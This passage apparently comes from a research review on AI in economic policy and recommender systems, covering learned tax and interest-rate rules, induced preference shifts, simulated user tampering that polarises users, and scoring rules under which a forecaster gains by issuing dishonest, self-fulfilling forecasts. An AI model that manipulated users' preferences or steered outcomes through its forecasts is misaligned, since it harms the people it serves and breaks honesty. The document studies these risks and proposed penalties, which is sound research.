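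The learned tax schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no tax. It significantly beat all three alternatives on a measure that gave more weight to the wellbeing of poorer players.

The players' behaviour matched the simulation less well. They often blocked one another's way to the wood and stone or trapped one another in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The schedule still worked with people who behaved differently from the workers it was designed for, which is encouraging, but the simulation didn't predict what those people would do.

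The test could not show whether the planner's advantage over the Saez formula is real. In simulation, the 2020 planner had beaten the formula by 16% on equality times productivity, partly because its taxes encouraged more trade, but the human game had no trade. The tax schedule used in the human game had also scored only about the same as the formula with simulated workers. The players were told the tax rates and had no reason to wonder what the government would do next, so the game left out the expectations that most concerned Lucas.

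Researchers can also train simulated people to imitate recorded human behaviour. Koster and colleagues' work on "democratic AI" uses models of how people vote, but Mi, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations*, consider its settings too simple for real economic policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) cites a 2025 review warning that such models are not robust to people who expect to be modelled and act strategically. Recordings of people who had no reason to mislead the planner don't show how they would behave if they had a reason.

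### Larger populations

Mi and colleagues treat economic policy as a *leader-follower game*, in which the government moves first and a large population of households responds. The algorithm holds the government's policy fixed while the households learn their best response to it. It then improves the policy given their responses, and repeats the two steps until the results barely change. To keep the calculation manageable, each household responds to the overall distribution of what others do, rather than to every other household separately.

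The simulated public reacts to policy over many periods by maximising a reward that the researchers chose. Mi and colleagues also report that households that adopted the learned policy ended up with more wealth and higher wellbeing than those that didn't. This gives people a reason to adopt the policy, but it doesn't mean they will.

According to Rawat, a 2025 account of the method claims four times the income per person achieved under the Saez formula, and nineteen times that under the 2022 US federal tax rates, in a simulated economy of 1,000 households calibrated to US data. A change to income tax is very unlikely to make a real country nineteen times richer, so the simulated economy probably responds to taxes in ways that a real one doesn't.

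Researchers check these systems by measuring how much a simulated household could still gain by changing its behaviour. A gain close to zero means the household has learned to pursue its goal well, but real people may have different goals. Even this check is often inconclusive. Rawat finds that for most such methods, "convergence" only means that training has stopped changing the policy. In one simulation with 100 workers, ten firms and a government, Curry and colleagues found several very different outcomes that were all roughly stable, as in the bank run example in the first section. Rawat notes that leading papers don't test whether a different starting point would change their results.

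Some recent work compares institutions instead of searching for a single best tax. In a 2025 climate model that Rawat describes, regions of the world learn how much to save, how much to cut emissions, what tariffs to charge, and how to negotiate. They negotiate either by each making offers to every other region or under rules that let them form a club, whose members agree on a minimum cut and charge tariffs on outsiders. The club sustained itself in the cases tested, and the two sets of rules led to clearly different climates and economies. Another 2025 system produces a range of policies with different trade-offs between warming and economic output, and leaves people to choose among them.

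### Learned interest-rate rules

Most work on interest rates pairs a sophisticated controller with a public that doesn't adapt. In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) fitted two models of the US economy, one linear and one a neural network, to 80 quarters of data from 1987 to 2007. They then trained an artificial central bank inside each model to keep inflation near 2% and output near normal.

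They compared the learned rules with what the Federal Reserve had done and with two well-known rules. Taylor's rule raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation and by half a point for each percent that output is above normal. The "balanced approach" responds twice as strongly to output. The loss is the average of the squared misses on inflation and output. The last column comes from a separate test in 11 other economic models, most of which assume that people are forward-looking. It gives the combined variance of inflation and output relative to Taylor's rule, so a number below 1 means a more stable economy than under Taylor's rule.

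| Rule | Loss in linear economy | Loss in neural-network economy | Variance in 11 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy | 1.91 | 1.91 | – |
| Taylor's rule | 1.96 | 7.36 | 1 |
| Balanced approach | 2.21 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Learned in linear economy | 1.80 | – | 0.88 |
| The same, using last quarter's data too | 1.87 | – | 0.79 |
| Learned in neural-network economy, linear rule | – | 1.18 | 1.11 |
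| The same, using last quarter's data too | – | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Learned in neural-network economy, nonlinear rule | – | 1.04 | not tested |

The best learned rule cuts the loss by 6% in the linear model of the economy and by about 45% in the neural-network model. But the choice of model matters more than the choice of rule. Taylor's rule does almost as well as the Federal Reserve in one model and very badly in the other, although both models are based on the same data.

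The neural network fits the data better, with an average squared error about a quarter lower. Strangely, it also predicts that higher interest rates raise inflation when output is below normal. In those conditions, a central bank following Taylor's rule responds to high inflation by raising rates, which causes more inflation. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that the pattern may come from the 1990s, when output recovered while inflation fell, partly because computers were getting cheaper. If so, the learned rule's large advantage is partly due to a coincidence of that period. The nonlinear rule without last quarter's data also lowers interest rates when inflation and output are both high, perhaps because that combination did not occur in the artificial bank's training.

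Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge that the Lucas critique applies to these comparisons, because they keep the fitted equations the same under every rule. They expect the effect to be small, since the Federal Reserve was already targeting inflation in practice during those years. The effect may be larger than they expect, because in the linear economy the learned rules kept interest rates higher on average than the Federal Reserve did over twenty years. By Leeper and Zha's measure, even a small deviation becomes a large one if it continues in the same direction for that long.

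The test in the 11 other models is stronger evidence, because most of those models recalculate people's expectations for each rule. Three of the four learned rules tested did better than Taylor's rule, but the best linear rule from the neural-network economy did worse. The nonlinear rules that produced the largest gains were too complicated to include in the test.

In *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy*, Flak (2025) trained a central bank in another simplified US economy and reduced its losses by 10–50% compared with Taylor rules. The learned rule also tracks the Federal Reserve's past decisions more closely than Taylor's original rule does (a correlation of 0.87 versus 0.77), though that doesn't necessarily make it a better policy. The artificial bank tends to keep output slightly below normal, perhaps to guard against a sudden burst of inflation.

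Flak also holds the public's equations fixed and leaves the Lucas critique for later work. He says it is hard to include because the training method must calculate the economy's next state from its current state and the bank's latest decision, and these aren't enough when the public has rational expectations. Flak hopes that reinforcement learning can eventually handle this, because systems trained with it have learned to play well against opponents who change their strategies. But in games such as chess and Go, the programmers know the rules exactly.

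More advanced learning methods don't always perform better. Rawat describes a 2025 comparison of nine algorithms on a model fitted to US data from 1955 to 2025. One of the simplest, which stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network, did best and beat a Taylor rule. The equations describing the public's behavior were again fixed, so the comparison shows only which algorithm best controls those equations.

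### Making the simulated public more realistic

Other research uses reinforcement learning to model the public. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a general approach to *bounded rationality*, the idea that people try to choose well but have limited knowledge and ability. This could help with the problem Moll raised, because households that learn from experience don't need to know how the whole economy works.

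Kaplowitz (2025), which Rawat summarises, makes one of the few direct comparisons between simulated and real behaviour. In US data, unemployed households that used to have few savings spend about 50 cents of each extra dollar from a government stimulus payment, while those that used to have more spend about 34 cents. The simulated households, which gradually learn how much to spend, show a similar gap of about 20 cents. They also continue to spend less after a spell of unemployment, as real households do. This match with real behaviour is better evidence than a high score in a simulation. However, Kaplowitz modelled households one at a time, and nobody has tested whether the results hold when their spending affects everyone else's income.

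*Economic World Model* (2026) trains a neural network on survey data to predict the decisions of a large, varied population of households. According to the paper, a network trained only to match households' circumstances with their decisions may fit the data but fail to predict how households adjust when their circumstances change, like the line fitted to past engineering enrolment in the fourth section. The paper's network therefore predicts how much each household's decision changes from one date to the next. It must match the behaviour of groups as well as individuals.

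This ties the simulated public more closely to real people, but only to their behaviour under policies governments have already tried. In this version the government also follows its past policy, so the simulation doesn't test how households would react to an AI planner.

*Economic World Model* notes that large language models could replace its household network. A language model could describe what a household might do in a situation no survey covers. But a convincing answer isn't evidence that people would behave that way, and a language model learns from text about people living under existing policies. Researchers would have to check its predictions against what people did after a real policy change, preferably one after the model's training data ends.

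### How far have officials gone?

Central banks have helped develop this research, but publishing a paper doesn't mean that a bank would let an AI system set interest rates. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, published Hinterlang and Tänzer's work as a discussion paper that represents only their opinions. The Bank of England published Chen and colleagues' model in September 2025 with a notice that it isn't a statement of the Bank's policy.

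Rawat's March 2026 survey gives examples of reinforcement learning in real use, including recommendations, online markets, inventory control, physical systems and the training of AI models. But the tax and interest-rate systems it describes ran in simulated economies. Zheng and colleagues state that their results are "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy."

Forecasting and advice are much easier for officials to accept. *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) supports using machine learning to spot financial trouble early and to give interest-rate setters better information about households. Flak says Federal Reserve policymakers already consult simple rules when they set rates, and imagines a learned rule becoming one more input. A committee can ignore a recommendation that looks strange, such as a rate cut when inflation and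 output are both high. But if the committee usually follows the advice, the public will learn to respond to the AI system's rule, whoever formally makes the decision.

*Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy* (Tilbury, 2022) suggests why adoption has been slow. Governments had made little use of earlier simulations with many interacting people because these needed a lot of computing power, their designers had to invent rules for how people behave, their results were hard to explain, and repeated runs could give different answers. Tilbury concluded that reinforcement learning helps only with the need to invent rules, and can make some of the other problems worse. The shortage of computing power is the easiest problem to solve with money, but a finance minister who has to defend a tax in public still needs an explanation for it.

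### Can AI replace simple rules?

Fernández-Villaverde, an economist who uses machine learning in his research, argues that it will not replace simple rules as the foundation of economic policy. By simple rules he mostly means the legal rules that let markets work, such as voluntary exchange and keeping agreements, rather than formulas like the Taylor rule. He gives three reasons.

His first reason is a lack of data. As a rule of thumb, training a complex neural network takes about 10 million examples, or perhaps 100,000 with great care. From 1947 to 2019, the United States produced 292 quarters of reliable data on output and spending, and researchers often discard the data from before the 1980s because the economy has changed so much. Waiting until 2050 would add only about 120 quarters. He therefore doubts that a neural network could replace the committee that sets US interest rates.

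The second is the Lucas critique, which Fernández-Villaverde illustrates with an airline that uses past sales to estimate how passengers respond to business-class prices. If the airline changes its rules for free upgrades, passengers' response to prices will change too, by an amount the airline can't estimate from the old data. The airline can try out new rules now and then, but governments have less room to experiment.

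He considers the third barrier the hardest to overcome. It comes from Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. Fernández-Villaverde's example is his own university department, which has to assign courses to about 32 teachers. A spreadsheet can find the best assignment in a couple of hours if everyone's preferences are known. But a professor who wouldn't mind teaching a large new course has a reason to hide this and ask for a small, familiar one. A better algorithm wouldn't solve this, because it would still rely on the preferences professors report.

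This is a strong argument against an AI system that decides what everyone should produce, but a much weaker one against a system that sets a tax or an interest rate, because governments already set these without knowing everyone's preferences. The AI Economist's planner couldn't observe its workers' skills. It set the tax rates and left the workers to decide what to gather, build and trade. Hayek's problem would return if an AI system set taxes person by person, which Zheng and colleagues mention as a possible use of richer data. Everyone would then have the same reason as the professor to mislead the system.

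The other two barriers also apply to human policymakers. The interest-rate committee has the same 292 quarters of data and has to guess how people will respond to a policy it hasn't tried. Fernández-Villaverde was writing about algorithms that fit patterns in data, and he accepts that machine learning can help estimate models based on people's motives. An AI system that builds and solves such models isn't limited to past patterns, and it could compare far more policies than a committee.

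That is the best case for AI in economic policy, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence about people. Fernández-Villaverde points out that a program can learn a game such as Go from data it generates by playing against itself millions of times. A simulated economy can produce just as much data, but if its designers are wrong about what people want or how they form expectations, more data will only make the planner better at governing simulated people who behave differently from real ones.

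## How can a recommender system change the preferences it serves?

The simulated workers in the AI Economist changed their behaviour when taxes changed, but their preferences stayed the same because the programmers had fixed them. A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products each person sees. Its designers can't assume that preferences are fixed, because people's tastes depend partly on what they have seen. An *induced preference shift* is a change in what people want that results from a system's attempts to satisfy them.

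### Learning from clicks

Most recommenders predict how a person will respond to each item and show the items with the highest predictions. One common method, collaborative filtering, bases these predictions on the responses of people with similar histories. If viewers who usually watch the same things as Ana finished a documentary, the system predicts that Ana will finish it too. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes the prediction as an average of other users' responses, weighted by their similarity to the user.

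A user's response can be a rating, but it is more often a click or the time spent watching. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that platforms have largely dropped ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. The system therefore treats what people do as evidence of what they like, which economists call revealed preference.

This evidence can mislead. NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs* describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues recorded the feeds of 715 American users of X. Likes and reposts generally matched the values users said they held. But users often replied to posts to argue with them, and a system that counts replies as interest will show users more posts they disagree with. The researchers think this may help explain why the values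 in recommended posts tended to conflict with the users' own.

Even when a click does reflect interest, we can't tell from the click alone what has changed in the user. Suppose Ana starts clicking on more videos about crime. Her behaviour has changed, but perhaps only because the system shows her more of them. She may also have come to believe that crime is rising, or she may be in an anxious mood this week. Her preference has changed only if she now likes crime stories more than she used to. Franklin and colleagues distinguish beliefs about what the world is like from preferences about what it should be like. They also stress that behaviour and preference affect each other, since people often come to like what they have got used to doing.

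### Two routes to a shift

Suppose a viewer clicks on item A half the time, however often she sees it. She clicks on item B with probability 0.4 at first, but she comes to like B more as she sees it. Each showing raises the probability by 0.02, up to a limit of 0.9. The table gives the average number of clicks from showing her only A or only B.

| Showings | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
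| 10 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 83.5 |

If the designers reward the system for clicks over ten showings, it does best by showing A, but over 100 showings it does best by showing B, even though the viewer prefers A at the start. By showing B, the system gives up less than a third of a click early on, on average, and ends up with a viewer who clicks 90% of the time. This is the first route to an induced preference shift, in which a system rewarded over a long horizon gains by making people easier to satisfy. In the fifth section's terms, the extra clicks come from steering rather than learning. The calculation is the same whether B is opera or gambling videos. Nobody has to program the shift as a goal, because a system that maximises total clicks can arrive at it by trial and error.

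The second way a system can change preferences requires no planning. Suppose A grows on the viewer just as fast as B does, and the system always shows whichever item she is more likely to click on now. It shows A, and after 20 showings her click rate for A has risen from 50% to 90%, while her click rate for B would still be 40%. Another viewer, who started with a slight preference for B, would end up with a strong one, so the two viewers would become much less alike. Each time the system retrains on the new data, it makes the same choices as before, so it has reached a performatively stable point.

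Some lab evidence supports the second route. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which people chose from rankings that updated as they chose. Compared with a neutral ranking, rankings that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement made the audience more polarised and led people to consume more ideologically extreme content. The experiments tested the two features together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

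### Can designers keep a system short-sighted?

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding a system only for the next click can fail to close off the first route. They call an incentive "hidden" if a system behaves as though it weren't there, and studied how changes in training can reveal it.

In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner can give up half a point in each round to add a full point to its reward in the next. A learner rewarded only for the current round should never invest this way, and ordinary training produced learners that almost never did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to invest scored well over later rounds, so they were copied. In large populations,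 the learners often came to invest, even though each still learned only from its current reward.

The same thing can happen without a population. Another standard method estimates the value of each action from the average reward that came with it. A learner usually repeats its last action, so a round in which it invests usually includes the extra point earned by investing in the round before. Investing then looks profitable even though it always lowers the current reward. In three of five runs, a learner that gave no weight to the future invested 80–90% of the time.

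A company could reproduce the first of these effects by hand. Suppose it tests two short-sighted recommenders on viewers like the one in the table, and a quirk makes one of them favour B. If the company compares them after 100 showings and keeps the one with more clicks, it will keep the one that changed its viewers' tastes, even though nobody planned to change them.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing an article raised readers' interest in its topic, and readers came back more often the more the top article interested them. The recommender's task was only to predict clicks. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

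The simulation shows that the choice of training method can affect how much recommendations change people. It can't show that recommendations do change people, because that was one of its assumptions. It also points to a complication in real data, where a site's average reader can become more extreme because moderates leave, even if no reader changes.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner that invested would leave the benefits to the next one. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well on the simulated news site.

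### Tampering with simulated voters

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines systems that plan ahead by design. It defines a recommender as exploiting *user tampering* if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't affect preferences. In the first version of the toy case, a recommender that learned to show B would meet this definition.

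Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of centrist and right-wing ones. Christopher Bail and colleagues had found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, so Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that each article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

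The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested what the user liked. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. It showed them left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to polarise centrists, so it showed them what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with types of user that were absent from its training.

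A much cruder recommender, which picked sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful one, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system kept learning to polarise people when it could have got about as many clicks without using polarisation as a strategy. But the result also suggests that tampering added few clicks, even in a simulation built to allow it. On a real platform, where clicks are noisier and users react in many different ways, a system might never find such a small advantage. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation shows tampering is possible but is weaker evidence of how it would look in practice.

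Sparr extended this work to deliberate manipulation by designing rewards that encouraged simulated recommenders to change users' political beliefs. An owner with a political aim could use such rewards to cause tampering that might otherwise arise by accident.

### Predicting the effect of an untried recommender

Those simulations relied on invented rules for how preferences change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed learning the rules from data, so that a company could estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it.

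In one model, a person's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, u(t), and each item is a similar list, x. The item's value to the person is u(t)·x, which is high when the two lists match. The person sees a selection of items and picks one, and is more likely to pick an item with a higher value. The company observes only which items the person was shown and which one they picked.

Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on these records to predict the next choice. The network must first estimate the person's current preferences from their past choices, and a fixed formula then turns those preferences into a probability for each item. To test a new recommender, they let it pick a set of items for a simulated person, use the network to simulate the person's choice, add both to the person's history, and repeat. Averaging over many simulated people gives a forecast of how preferences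 would change.

The next step is to judge the change. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good and bad changes. They instead list some *safe shifts* that they think are unlikely to do much harm, and measure how far a recommender departs from them. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which they approximate by how preferences would evolve if a person saw random selections. The distance from a safe shift is

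D = sum over t of the average of [u(t)·x(t) − u_safe(t)·x(t)]

where x(t) is the item the person chose and u_safe(t) is what their preferences would have been under the safe shift. D is large when people value what they are watching only because their tastes have moved. If click probability stands for value in the toy case, a viewer who has come to love B values it at 0.9 by her new tastes and 0.4 by her original ones, so each further showing adds 0.5 to D.

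Finally, they train recommenders to score well by people's tastes at the time, their initial tastes and their natural tastes all at once, which penalizes the recommenders for shifting preferences. The table shows the results for simulated users with and without this penalty.

| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time | By initial tastes | By natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
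| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender moved almost everyone's preferences to the same place, where users chose more predictably. Users valued what they got, but judged by their initial tastes, its value was slightly negative. The short-sighted recommender moved preferences in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalty kept preferences much closer to the safe shifts and reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%. The penalised systems had high totals, as expected, since Carroll and colleagues trained them to maximise that total. The 30% reduction is more informative because it is the engagement a company would have to give up to use the penalty.

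The recommenders in the table trained on the simulated users themselves, which a company couldn't safely do with real people. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on the network's imitation of those users, the penalty still raised the total from 3.36 to 15.52. But the network's estimate of the total without the penalty was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company relying on such estimates would have ranked the two systems correctly but badly underestimated how harmful the worse one was.

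The network learned from people's reactions to old recommenders but had to predict their reactions to a new one, which is the difficulty Lucas raised. Carroll and colleagues hope that data from many different recommenders would help, much as training on many policy rules helped Xu's networks.

They also set up the simulation so that the recommender would gain from manipulation, and they had to assume a formula linking preferences to choices. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can infer from behaviour alone both what people want and how rationally they pursue it.

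Which shifts count as safe is debatable too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people change without any manipulation, and that many changes are good for them, as when a news feed keeps them informed. A penalty for any departure from a person's initial tastes would discourage these good changes too. The random feed is a better standard in this respect, but months of watching random videos would also influence a person.

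### What happened when researchers changed real feeds?

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders harmfully influence preferences in practice. According to the 2023 paper, companies rarely let outsiders experiment on their recommenders when the results could embarrass them. Researchers have since found ways around this, including browser extensions that rearrange a feed after the platform has sent it. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) proposes using open platforms instead.

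The largest of the recent experiments lasted six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. A browser extension left some participants' feeds unchanged and gave the other participants one of five alternative rankings, which promoted content such as respectful discussion, posts that appeal to both parties, or reliable news.

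The main outcome was *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Across the five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is as much as it has grown, on average, every two and a half years. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

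The effect is tiny, and it was one of ten main outcomes. Even if the rankings had changed nothing, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant result among ten independent outcomes. However, all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction. An earlier experiment on X by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, which Stray and colleagues summarise, moved hostile political posts down the feed and also reduced the gap, by 2.1 points in ten days. Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that changing a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. They don't show that ordinary feeds made people hostile in the first place, because the new rankings could calm people even if something else had made them angry.

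The alternative rankings reduced daily use by about 20 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by about 20 seconds on X. So less divisive feeds don't always reduce the time people spend on a platform, though people did report slightly worse experiences.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's own algorithm by paying 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The chronological feed shows only posts from accounts a person follows, newest first.

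Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. But among the 3,759 people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on their opinions.

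The likely explanation is that people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. Of those who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Once someone follows an account, its posts keep appearing after the algorithm is turned off. People who had chosen the chronological feed might also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which would make the two groups hard to compare.

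The choice of whom to follow is the outcome in these experiments that comes closest to a preference in Carroll and colleagues' sense, since it reflects what people want to see. The other outcomes are mostly opinions and feelings. It is also unclear which route produced these effects. The algorithm favoured activists from each user's own side, which is consistent with amplifying existing tastes. But it raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents, which amplification doesn't explain. None of the experiments compared a long-horizon recommender with a short-sighted one, so the first route remains untested outside simulations.

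These results change how to read the best-known null findings, which are compatible with the algorithms having influenced users before the experiments began. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources found none either. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched an algorithm off.

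### What can short experiments rule out?

Slow shifts are hard to detect. The gap in Americans' feelings about the two parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year. Even if social media feeds caused all of that growth, seven weeks of it would come to 0.08 points, far too little for any of these experiments to detect.

Gauthier and colleagues found almost exactly zero effect on partisanship and affective polarisation, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 standard deviations. Even a shift that small, repeated every seven weeks, would add up to about 0.3 standard deviations in a year. In a summary from the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues may move within weeks while deeper political identities take much longer.

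Experiments on individuals also leave the rest of the platform unchanged. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people who post learn from ranking systems what spreads, which gradually changes what everyone can see. A participant given a different feed still chooses from posts written for the old algorithm. For this reason, Stray and colleagues expect that changing a whole platform would have larger effects than those they measured, but they couldn't test this.

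Still, the null results count against strong claims. If feeds quickly turned ordinary users into extremists, experiments with thousands of people would have detected it. Six months is also long enough for some slower effects to appear, since Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. American polarisation has been rising for four decades, since long before social media feeds existed. An effect too slow for any experiment to detect may still exist, but anyone who claims it does needs other evidence.

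Carroll and colleagues (2023) also note that a system has little to gain from manipulating people who are hard to change. If each showing of item B raised the viewer's chance of clicking by 0.001 instead of 0.02, B would get 45 clicks over 100 showings and A would get 50. The system would have to show B more than 200 times before B got more clicks than A would have over the same number of showings. The first route is therefore most plausible for tastes that change easily, or for systems that serve the same person for years and are rewarded for the whole period.

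### Beyond the Lucas critique

In Lucas's examples, people respond to a new policy rule by changing what they do, while their tastes stay the same. A firm buys more machines when it expects a tax credit to end, but its goal is still profit. Because tastes stay fixed, an economist can hold them constant when predicting how people will behave under an untried rule, and can also use them to judge the result.

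A recommender that changes tastes affects both uses. The prediction problem is the more familiar one. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users follow an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to have, given what they expect the recommender to offer. A modeller could treat that tendency as policy-invariant and work out how tastes would respond to each recommender, as Lucas proposed doing for decisions under each rule. The modeller would need good evidence about how tastes form, and would again have to assume something about what people expect.

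The standard for judging the result is harder to replace. In the inflation example, the controller's loss is U² + π² under every policy, so zero inflation is better than 5% inflation whichever one results. The recommenders have no such common measure. Of the four recommenders in Carroll and colleagues' table, the long-horizon one without a penalty is the best by the tastes people had while using it and the worst by the tastes they started with, so even a perfect forecast of how each recommender would change people's tastes wouldn't settle which to deploy.

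## What should a controller aim at when it can move its own target?

Suppose people consume 10 units a year and hope for 12. Policy A would raise consumption to 11. Policy B would leave consumption at 10 but lower hopes to 9, perhaps through a publicity campaign. If satisfaction is consumption minus hopes, it starts at −2 and would rise to −1 under A and 1 under B. A controller that maximises measured satisfaction will therefore choose B, even though only A brings people closer to what they originally hoped for.

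A recommender that changes its viewers' tastes raises the same difficulty. One way to avoid it might be to leave people's wishes out of the goal and reward the controller only for accurate predictions.

### Is accuracy a neutral goal?

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and the outcome into a score. It is *proper* if a forecaster can't expect a better score by reporting something other than what it believes. Squared error is proper, so someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain minimizes their expected squared error by saying 70%.

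This only works if the forecast doesn't affect the rain. A forecaster that can influence an event can lower its expected squared error by making the outcome more certain, as with the coin in the fifth section.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, match the probability of a run that results from publishing them, but none of the three minimises expected squared error. A forecast of 100% makes a run about 95% likely, so its expected error is only 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10% and 0.078 for the best low forecast, about 3%. A system that maximises accuracy by this measure will therefore forecast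 a 100% chance of a run and make one very likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, sometimes rewards a dishonest forecast, even when only one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, and leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. When an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. They proved that no rule can do this for events with three or more outcomes, which include most things an economic controller would forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found rules that remove the incentive to forecast yes-or-no events dishonestly, in a model that includes audits.

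In the two-policy example, suppose that A raises consumption to 11 on average but could leave it at either 9 or 13. The best forecast for A is 11, with an expected squared error of 4. Consumption under B is certain, so the error is zero. A controller that chooses policies to make its forecasts accurate will therefore choose B or do nothing, which is just as predictable. This aim counts against any policy with uncertain results, however good they are on average. Krueger and colleagues point out that a recommender can also improve its accuracy by driving away the users who are hardest to predict.

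A forecasting system may steer outcomes even if its designers don't directly reward steering. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a system trained only on historical data, where its forecasts could not have changed anything. If the system has learned to pick forecasts by their expected score, it may start to steer outcomes once people act on its forecasts.

Repeated retraining avoids this incentive, because each new model treats the latest data as given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that it leads to honest forecasts. But in their bank example, 10% and 90% are both honest forecasts, and retraining settles at 10% if it starts from a forecast below 60% and at 90% if it starts above.

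### Forecasts that pass the tests and explain nothing

Perdomo's 2025 example from the first section shows how little this kind of honesty can guarantee. His tests check for patterns in a forecaster's errors. Each test gives a weight to every combination of a person's characteristics and the forecast they received, and the forecaster passes if the weighted errors average almost zero. For example, a forecaster that is too optimistic about young borrowers would fail a test that gives weight only to the young.

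In his example, an event's chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. The forecaster picks at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number. The event then happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and about 49% of the time after the second, so the errors cancel. Only a test that treats almost identical forecasts very differently could separate the two, so the forecaster passes all other tests.

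Its expected squared error is still about 0.25, the highest performative risk of any forecast. Forecasting 0% or 100% would have an expected error of 0.01, because the outcome would then match the forecast 99% of the time.

A lower performative risk isn't necessarily better for people. If the event is a loan default, forecasting 100% for everyone is as accurate as forecasting 0%, but under the 100% forecast nearly everyone defaults. Perdomo notes that a designer could instead use a loss that rewards a particular outcome, but then the designer has to say which outcome is good.

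### Asking for a forecast of each policy

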